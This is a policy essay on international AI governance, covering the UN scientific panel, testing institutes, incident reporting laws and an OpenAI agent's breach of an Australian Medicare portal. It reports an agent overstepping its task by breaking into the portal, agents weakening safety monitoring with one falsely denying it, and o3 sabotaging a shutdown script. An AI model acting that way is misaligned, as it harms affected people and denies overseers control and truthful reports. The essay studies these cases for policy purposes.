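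The Safety Report and the UN panel differ more outside frontier risk. The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, and concentrates on what it can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. The UN panel also covers farming, schools, jobs, languages and children's rights, which many developing countries care about more. Its members come from every region, and the General Assembly appointed them by vote. A sensible division of labour would leave the detailed work on frontier models to the Safety Report and have the UN panel present the report's conclusions to governments that had no part in writing it. Nobody has formally agreed to this division, so for now it depends largely on Bengio.

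### The network of government institutes

Reviews of published research can cover only what someone has already measured, so some governments have set up institutes to test AI models. Nine countries and the EU link their institutes in a network. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network's founding document, the *Mission Statement* of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, committed members to align their research, testing and guidance on AI safety.

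In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made membership easier for the United States, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

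The network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The institutes gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI systems that graded the answers also varied in reliability. A pass in English may therefore give Kenya little evidence of how safe a model is in Kiswahili.

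The third exercise tested AI agents. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests. Because agent testing was so new, the institutes focused more on how to run the tests than on the models' scores.

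These exercises led to agreed methods. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should state in advance what a test is for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not agreed on how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, or on how to test a whole system, with its tools and users, instead of the model alone. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents as help for outside evaluators. Governments are learning from each other here, if modestly, because institutes in Tokyo and London can use each other's results when they use the same method.

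China and India are not members of the group that tests models, and the United States participates only partly. The US standards agency published the agreed methods, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* shows, but the United States is not listed as a participant in the language and agent tests. The UN panel does have Chinese members, but it faces American opposition. The bodies that produce evidence are therefore divided along much the same lines as the forums that are supposed to use it.

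An institute needs a national law or the developer's consent to examine a company's unreleased model, because membership doesn't give it that right. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to give outside evaluators access to their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful. An evaluator who sees only what the company has prepared, or who cannot publish a bad result, adds little to what governments know.

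### What companies report to the OECD

The G7's Hiroshima process instead collects information from the companies themselves. Its code of conduct lists eleven actions, such as testing for risks before release and reporting on a model's limits. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. It is a seven-part questionnaire that covers, among other things, how a company identifies risks, secures its models, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Twenty organisations published answers that April, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

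Anyone can compare companies' answers to the OECD framework and more easily notice when one company describes a practice that another doesn't mention. But participation is voluntary, companies answer in their own words, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. The framework therefore collects evidence about companies' stated policies but very little about how their models behave.

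The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* describes the Hiroshima process as one of many sets of principles, which have multiplied faster than the means to carry them out. It calls for common reporting standards and shared test methods, arguing that technical cooperation need not wait for political agreement. The institute network supports that view, since its members kept working together while their governments disagreed about global governance. Even with common standards, reports would show only what companies chose to disclose unless someone could check them.

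### Nobody has to answer

Governments could ignore the panel's evidence even if it were timely, independent and complete. Under the founding resolution, the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs may discuss their work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution "encourages" UN agencies to take the findings into consideration, but no government has to accept them, reject them or explain itself. The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference during the review that begins in September 2027, well before the members finish their terms.

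The Center on International Cooperation would like the new Co-Chairs of the Dialogue to use the panel's work as a "scientific compass" when they prepare the May 2027 session. That would help with the agenda, but whether it happens depends on who the Co-Chairs are.

In September 2026, the panel finished its brief on the OpenAI agents two days before Bengio addressed the Security Council. The Council had the evidence in time but did not act. The United States and Russia objected, and no rule required the Council to take up the findings afterwards.

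Climate negotiators also fail to act on evidence, but they have to do so in public. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the climate talks "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming and would agree only to "note" it. The report was on the meeting's agenda, so everyone could see which governments had objected.

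## Do governments learn from AI failures in other countries?

Some of the most effective safety rules began with a single accident. Getting from an accident to a better rule takes six steps: detecting the failure, reporting it to a body that can act, investigating the cause, sharing the findings with others who face the same risk, revising the rule, and checking that people follow it. If any step fails, another country may suffer the same accident.

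Countries have followed these steps across borders in civil aviation for decades. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, has governed accident investigations since 1951. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, maintains the annex.

### How aviation learns from a crash

Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and each may send a representative to take part. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so they do not assign blame. They should publish a final report within a year if they can. A government that receives a safety recommendation from another country has 90 days to explain what action it is taking, or why it will take none.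 Governments do not have to respond in this way to the UN panel's findings on AI.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 led to a new international standard.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detect | The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board |
| Report | The crash site was in international waters, so responsibility passed to France, which had registered the aircraft |
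| Investigate | French investigators worked with representatives of countries including Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States. The beacons on the flight recorders had batteries for about 30 days, and searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage |
| Share | The investigators published a first report after a month. In a second, that December, they recommended beacons that transmit for 90 days |
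| Revise | ICAO changed its standard to 90 days and gave airlines until January 2018 to comply |
| Check | ICAO audits how governments oversee aviation, and governments must declare where their rules differ from its standards |

Even this process was slow. When Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished in March 2014, its beacons still had 30-day batteries because the deadline for replacing them was almost four years away. Sharing findings does not guarantee that anyone acts on them in time. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and investigators published preliminary findings within about a month. Airlines kept flying the model until another one crashed in Ethiopia the following March. Governments sometimes withhold findings too. China published no final report in the three years after a China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022.

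The first step, detecting a failure, is also easier in aviation because a missing airliner is obvious. An AI agent that breaks into a computer may leave clear evidence only in its developer's logs.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

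The breach took weeks to detect. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia, which runs the portal, does not appear to have noticed anything before OpenAI contacted it.

OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, and offered to brief the agency's security staff. The staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach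 nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said publicly that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He had good reason to complain, but his own government had also been slow to pass on the warning.

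The investigation was quick but not independent. The prime minister's department ran a "rapid review" with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had breached. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld its findings. The emails and messages became public on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman requested them.

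In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, now public in full, the prime minister's department (PM&C) calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but describes the company's cooperation since then as constructive. It also criticises the government, whose procedures worked well for attacks by malicious hackers but were not designed for an agent that broke in while doing research. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

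So far, Australia has mostly planned new rules rather than adopted them. The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government intends to legislate in 2027. It wants a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). No other government appears to have changed a rule because of the Medicare case.

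### When a company publishes its failures

Australian officials had already learned from a different OpenAI failure, the Hugging Face break-in, which the company disclosed in July and the UN panel later assessed. By 27 July the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, was urging organisations to take care when deploying AI agents, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). At the time, ASD did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal five weeks earlier.

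So a government can learn from a foreign AI failure within days if the company involved discloses the failure. OpenAI has since disclosed many more. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Four days later, ABC News reported two newer cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents that PM&C considers comparable to the Medicare breach.

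These accounts are useful warnings, and publishing them risks a company's reputation. But OpenAI decides which cases to describe and how much to reveal, and many of the accounts appeared months after the events. A foreign regulator that wants to know how often such failures happen would also need the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. A competitor that publishes nothing may have agents that behave better, or it may not have looked for failures.

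### Who must report what

Three laws replace some of this discretion with duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has required reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
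| What they report | Catastrophic harm; deaths or injuries from loss of control or from stolen or altered models; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
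| How fast | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because nobody died or was injured and the agent did not deceive the company. New York's law probably would not have required a report either. The EU's code comes closest, since it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is doubtful whether this breach was serious enough and whether the rule covers an unreleased internal agent. The October case, in which an agent weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied it, fits the American definitions better, but the developer must report such a case only if the deception showed a materially higher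 risk of catastrophe.

Reporting deadlines can also shorten only part of the delay, because they start only once the developer knows about a breach. OpenAI told Australia 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before its security team recorded what had happened, and at least 29 passed afterwards. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 15 August, 57 days after the breach. To shorten the rest of the delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

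None of the three laws requires anyone to warn a foreign country when harm occurs there. California's emergency office may pass reports to other state officials and the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary. Anyone abroad can read it, but it will combine cases and omit names.

The EU goes further. A report can reach several member states, and the AI Act allows officials to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. But the Act doesn't require them to share it, and a country without such an arrangement gets nothing. Annex 13, by contrast, lists the foreign governments that must be notified of a crash. The planned US–China incident channel would connect only two governments, so most countries would still depend on companies to inform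 them voluntarily unless states agreed on a general notification rule.

### What the OECD can see

The OECD launched its AI Incidents Monitor in November 2023 to build a worldwide record of AI incidents without requiring anyone to report them. Software scans news articles from many countries, picks out those that describe harm or possible harm from AI, and groups those about the same event. Researchers and officials can search the results for free.

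Monitoring the press costs little and needs no treaty, but it can detect an event only after journalists report it. News outlets did not report the Medicare breach until September, so the OECD's software could not have found it during the summer. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, now has an entry on the breach, based on later reports. Press coverage is also a poor measure of how often AI fails. If newspapers write more about AI this year than last, the number of recorded incidents may rise even if failures have become rarer. Failures in countries with censorship or few technology reporters are likely to go unrecorded.

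In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents, with 29 items such as the type of system, the harm and the people affected. Only seven items are mandatory, and no government has to use the format. If California, New York and the EU adopted it, officials elsewhere could compare the information those three publish, but they still would not see confidential reports.

### Weaknesses in encryption

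Some discoveries are too dangerous to publish in full. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

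This case is an AI-driven discovery rather than an accident, but it raises the same question of who learns about the danger. The public first heard about it on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US agencies announced discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

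Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists on 3 December that the centre already knew of the discovery from its American partner, through classified channels. He confirmed that it was new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the discoverers to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

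It is less clear what other governments knew. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that Australian agencies joined the call for a faster move. Canada followed on 5 December with general guidance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) warns that AI-assisted mathematics may weaken some forms of encryption. The European Commission said it shared the American concerns, and German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines, according to Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. Their comments came the day after the American announcement. Neither Canada's guidance nor the reports from Europe show whether Washington had briefed Canadian or European officials.

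At least one private company, the American internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal", as quoted in YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). Briefing Cloudflare was practical because it handles a large share of the world's web traffic and can upgrade its encryption centrally, but it meant that access to the information depended on being useful and being trusted in Washington. A government that was neither had to rely on press releases, even if its banks and ministries used the same algorithms.

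The arrangement within the United States is also opaque. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that NSA oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime". Other governments cannot copy or join this system because they have not seen its rules.

### When secrecy is justified

Security is the best reason for withholding the details. If the companies named the algorithms and published their methods, attackers could start work at once, but organisations would need years to replace the encryption in all their equipment. Spies and criminals can also record encrypted traffic today and decode it later, so publication could expose old messages that no upgrade can protect.

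Secrecy gives defenders less time than it seems to, though. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third developer may well do the same, possibly in a country that would not tell Washington. The joint statement concedes that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". The time is useful only if defenders use it to upgrade, and they have to decide how urgent that is without knowing what is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own upgrades, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Britain, which had some inside knowledge, kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. Outsiders can't tell whether British officials consider the danger modest or think a faster move is impossible.

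Partial secrecy causes its own problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their public statements.

Rivalry makes sharing harder still. A government that warns a rival about a software weakness reveals what its own laboratories can do and gives up the chance to use that weakness to read the rival's messages. The NSA protects American networks and also breaks foreign codes, so even an ally may wonder whether the agency is delaying a warning to protect the public or so it can exploit the weakness.

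Liability matters more in cases like Medicare. A company that reports quickly and in detail also gives evidence to prosecutors and to anyone who wants to sue it. Australia's review asks officials to consider mandatory reporting and options for a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Both may be sensible, but together they could make developers report late and say as little as possible. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping safety investigations separate from the proceedings that assign blame, where companies can still face punishment.

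ASD already uses a similar separation for ordinary cyberattacks. It tells victims that it "is not a regulator" and will not pass on what they report without their consent. It also removes secrets from its own intelligence so it can warn others. Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, reports that ASD issued more than 1,100 warnings based on declassified intelligence in the year to June 2026. In May it alerted 340 organisations to flaws in a web-hosting program, and more than 60 of them turned out to have suffered incidents. A similar international service for AI could tell governments what to fix without revealing who had reported the problem or how an attack worked.

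How much such a service should publish depends on the case. A full account of the encryption flaws could help attackers for years. In October, however, Australia could have sent other governments an account of how the agent got past the blocks on the Services Australia portal and why OpenAI took weeks to notice. Because Services Australia had already closed the hole, the account would have given attackers little, and it would have helped every other government that runs a public data portal.

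## Is a dispersed system a failure, or is it better suited to AI?

If Australia had wanted to warn other governments about the Medicare breach, it could have written to the OECD, the UN's scientific panel, the network of testing institutes or its intelligence allies. None of them had a duty to pass the warning on. Many scholars of international institutions still think a single central body for AI would be worse than this dispersed system.

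Defenders of dispersion draw on regime complex theory, which Kal Raustiala and David Victor developed in a 2004 study of the overlapping rules on plant genes. The theory drops the assumption that one subject needs one institution and examines how several institutions affect each other. Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, compares such systems by roughly how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ (diversity), how much they overlap (density) and whether any outranks the others (hierarchy). Geith and co-authors later coded more than a hundred AI institutions. According to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the coding showed no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little specialisation by function. The lack of specialisation is a problem for defenders of dispersion, who usually expect a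 division of labour.

### The case for many bodies

Klein and Patrick give three reasons for spreading AI governance across several institutions in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). First, governments have to study AI, set standards, widen access and limit military dangers, and these jobs need different skills. Second, the jobs suit different groups of countries, since almost every country wants access to AI but only a few might agree on strict testing. Third, small groups can begin with voluntary promises sooner than a treaty could be ratified.

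Their best example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but it rates countries' laws, and banks cut their business with countries on its blacklist. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. So a small group of countries can make rules that matter worldwide. But a blacklist works best against countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them, and in recent years the countries on this one have been North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A similar list for AI would put little pressure on the United States, which supplies the chips and models that other countries would have to refuse.

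*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) compares AI governance with the internet, which has no central governing body and can reroute data when one path fails. It traces how an idea spread through such a network. In 2016 Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers, the OECD took it on and turned it into its 2019 principles, and the G20 then drew on them. Governments produced the G7's code of conduct and the Bletchley declaration within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group that supports the code.

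A universal body would probably have been slower. But these examples show that ideas spread through networks, which is easier than constraining anyone. Kerry and colleagues also overstate one result, writing that all 46 Council of Europe members and 36 others had signed the AI convention, when the Council of Europe counted only 21 signatories as late as June 2026. (Meta and Microsoft are donors to Brookings, which published the paper and says that donations do not influence its findings.)

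Another argument for a dispersed system is that duplication creates natural experiments, in which some efforts succeed and others fail. But people can learn from these experiments only if somebody measures the results, and the UN's scientific panel found that hardly anyone measures the effects of AI rules. The argument that a dispersed system is resilient is also incomplete. The network of testing institutes has kept working with only partial American participation, so such a system can survive a member's absence. But the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and extra institutions cannot make up for losing it.

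*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) offers the largest body of evidence. Turbov's project at Cambridge analysed a decade of policy documents, 1,041 in all, from international bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The organisations' priorities were converging on matters such as accountable algorithms, data protection and help for workers, although Turbov had expected them to split along geopolitical lines.

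APEC, ASEAN and the African Union all want AI decisions to be open to challenge, but their methods differ. APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum, stresses human oversight, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures. Turbov calls this "functional equivalence" and argues that governments could recognise each other's rules without making them identical. He also expects such convergence to outlast negotiated agreements, because it comes from shared problems that diplomatic disputes don't remove.

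However, the documents show only what organisations wrote, and the essay gives no measure of how similar their priorities are. The organisations are also less independent than the argument requires, since the G20 endorsed the OECD's principles and the African Union is a member of the G20. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the EU and China and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments can all speak of "AI safety" while governing fundamentally different things. For example, the G20 shares a principle of fairness, but Europeans and Chinese apply it very differently to facial recognition.

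Turbov is still right that describing AI as a race between two superpowers leaves out a lot of cooperation. He recommends more cooperation mostly in climate, health, education, farming and cybersecurity. Progress in these areas would help many countries, but it would not show when to stop training a dangerous model.

### When do many bodies work?

Other fields have had overlapping institutions for longer than AI has. *Governing in Complexity* (Schmidtke and Hofmann, 2026) reviewed 15 case studies, including work on trade, climate, health and migration, and concluded that having many bodies is neither good nor bad in itself. A dispersed system tends to work when it has a recognised centre and the powerful states broadly agree. In climate policy, the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement give other bodies something to align with. During the global financial crisis, the G20, the Financial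 Stability Board and the Basel Committee on banking acted quickly because each had a clear role. Migration has no such centre and states disagree deeply about it, so regional arrangements have multiplied without forming a coherent system.

AI currently meets neither condition. It has no core institution, and Washington rejects global governance while Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel. Founding a central body might not solve the problem, because agreement among powerful states may produce both a recognised centre and good results. If so, a central body without that agreement would achieve little. Calling climate governance a success is also generous, since emissions have mostly kept rising.

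*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds a more hopeful precedent in the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's 1990 study of fisheries and water management, which showed that overlapping groups can look after a shared resource without a single authority. But in the arrangements that lasted, users could usually watch each other and impose penalties that grew with repeated offences. Governments cannot see inside each other's AI laboratories, and no international AI body can penalise a developer.

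### Six criteria for centralising

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other institutions to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a central body. (Maas's 2025 book, which Chesterman reviewed, also treats AI governance as a regime complex.) Of the paper's six criteria, two favour a single body, two favour a dispersed system, and two depend on how the institutions are designed. The last column of the table applies the criteria to AI in 2026.

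| Criterion | Favours | Historical case | AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | No AI body has this effect on others |
| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain small delegations | Four high-level meetings in about a month in the summer |
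| Speed and flexibility | Many bodies | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 from 1986 | UN members need at least three years to create one forum and decide whether to keep it |
| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join | Over 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi statement, which is voluntary |
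| Forum shopping | Depends | Rich states moved talks on intellectual property between UN bodies and then to the WTO | Most states could negotiate on autonomous weapons elsewhere, but probably without the main military powers |
| Coordination | Depends | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades | The Council of Europe borrowed the OECD's definition of AI |

Forum shopping means choosing or creating the forum most likely to produce the outcome one wants. It can break a deadlock, as it did when campaigners moved the landmine issue out of the slow talks under the 1980 weapons treaty. More often it helps the powerful, who can more easily switch forums.

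The hardest trade-off to avoid is between breadth and depth. Cihon and colleagues write that a central body would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". They also warn that a badly designed body could survive for years and block better ones. They don't recommend either model outright, but suggest watching whether institutions contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without central direction.

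As of 2026, open contradictions between international AI rules are still rare, partly because the rules require so little. Coordination has improved in some areas, such as the testing institutes' shared methods. The main disappointment is the gaps in what the rules cover. In 2020 the three scholars listed AI-enabled cyberwarfare and very capable general systems among the problems not clearly covered by international law, and in 2026 no international body had the authority to investigate the Medicare breach.

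### Who bears the costs

States dissatisfied with existing institutions can found rival ones, which the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call competitive regime creation. Guey and colleagues looked for this by coding 15 AI bodies and documents. Each one's score was its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness minus its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2 and the design for China's WAICO scored +2. Bodies that admit only states with certain values tended to emphasise rights and safety, while WAICO's planned membership rules had no such test. The scores depend on the coders' judgement, and WAICO was still a proposal when Guey and colleagues wrote. But if the scores are right, a government that dislikes human rights conditions now has an alternative.

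The burden of a dispersed system on companies and public agencies is mostly paperwork. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among specialists who broadly agreed that the number of rules and standards was not itself the problem. But terms, definitions and scope differ between jurisdictions, and some participants said that reconciling them is hardest for small organisations and the public sector. One inexpensive remedy is to map the overlaps between frameworks, so that a company that has met one can see how much of another it already meets.

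Mapping which institution does what cannot fill gaps that nobody has accepted responsibility for. The UN Dialogue and the scientific panel both exclude military AI, the testing institutes cannot stop a release, and the Security Council has only held briefings. A severe danger can therefore go unaddressed even if each body does its job properly.

### Strengthening what exists

Roberts and colleagues take a middle position. They judge institutions by whether they help states coordinate for mutual benefit and whether they make decisions democratically. An "IAEA for AI" looks unworkable to them because it would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' development work. They note that the real IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. New specialised bodies could also scatter authority further. They would prefer existing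 institutions to share information, align their targets and create ways to settle conflicts between them, with guidance from an expert body.

They suggested the OECD as a stopgap for the expert role. To answer the objection that it is predominantly European, they suggested that the more representative G20 could delegate the work to it, as it had done with parts of international tax policy. That precedent is less encouraging than it looked in 2024. Schmidtke and Hofmann use tax as an example of fragmentation, because the OECD and the UN now run parallel frameworks with different members and priorities. The G20 had delegated the work to capable staff, but many developing countries still wanted a forum of their own.

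The UN has since set up a more representative scientific panel on AI, but governments are free to ignore it, which is the main weakness of the middle position. Better links between institutions help when governments want roughly the same result and lack information or a common procedure, but officials can exchange documents for years without settling a disagreement over what the result should be.

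### The case against a strong agreement

Most of this debate assumes that strict limits on AI would be desirable if states could agree on them. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that such limits would harm the United States, because American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while China's leaders would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in advanced models and hardware.

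They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and inspectors would find no change to count. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms treaties, and note that technology and training from Atoms for Peace sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Their alternative is for Washington to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, cloud computing, software and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as it can. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the article's middle section, which contains the argument about verification.)

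The fear of cheating is reasonable, since the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite agreeing to ban such weapons. But that ban had no inspectors. Under the 1987 missile treaty, which had them, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles it covered, although the United States later accused Russia of breaking it. This history is a strong argument against agreements that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against agreements with good verification.

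Whether limits would favour China depends on their terms. A fixed ceiling on capability would let China catch up, but a freeze on new computing capacity would preserve a large American lead. Beijing might well reject such a freeze, which would make an agreement hard to reach but would not make it harmful to the United States.

Their alternative also needs much of the monitoring they consider impractical. They want controls on chips "already in the wild" and on cloud access, so officials would have to know where the chips are and who is using them. They describe how existing controls leak, with servers allegedly diverted through Singapore and Chinese organisations seeking to rent restricted chips. If large computing sites are visible enough for export controls to work, some verification of a treaty should also be possible, although a Chinese data centre is harder to inspect than an ally's.

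Speed offers little protection against a system that its own developers cannot control, because such a system would be dangerous to Americans even if an American company had built it first. Dodge and Hochberg cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to find a way to control the spread of such technology.

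Their objections also apply mainly to limits on capability. Klein and Patrick point out in the Carnegie Endowment paper that Cold War rivals also used voluntary confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and invitations to observe military exercises. These made misunderstandings less likely without requiring either side to give up weapons.

### Technical standards and dangerous capabilities

A common format for reporting the results of AI safety tests would suit a dispersed system. Two countries can benefit from it even if nobody else joins, and each country that joins makes it more useful. A company that refuses to use it mostly hurts itself, because foreign customers and regulators cannot easily read its reports. If two formats are in use, companies waste some money until one becomes standard or someone writes a converter. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards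 organisations, has members from 59 countries, including the United States and China, and had published 21 AI standards by early 2025.

Standards can also contain political choices, such as how much bias a hiring system may show. Roberts and colleagues warn that civil society groups often lack the money and expertise to take part in these decisions, and that companies can choose whichever of several overlapping standards bodies suits them. A dispersed system is therefore better suited to setting a file format than to deciding people's rights.

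A limit on dangerous capabilities has the opposite incentives. Suppose that ten developers could each build a model that helps amateurs make a deadly pathogen, and that each has an independent 20% chance per year of publishing one. Without a limit, the chance of at least one release within a year is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If nine developers comply with a ban and the tenth does not, the chance falls to 20% a year. That reduction is large enough to make a partial ban worth having. But over ten years the tenth developer brings the chance back to 89%, and nobody can withdraw a published model. Partial compliance gives governments time, which is valuable if they use it to prepare defences. A successful standard attracts new members, whereas a partial ban may put growing pressure on its members to leave, because the holdout can win their customers.

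*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It finds that regime complex theory describes the governance of commercial AI reasonably well but fails for strategic development, where rival blocs face each other and few institutions overlap. The distinction is useful but imperfect, because the same model can serve a bank and an army. Standards can also support limits, because governments need an agreed way to measure a dangerous capability before they can ban it, and a dispersed network of testing institutes can develop that measure.

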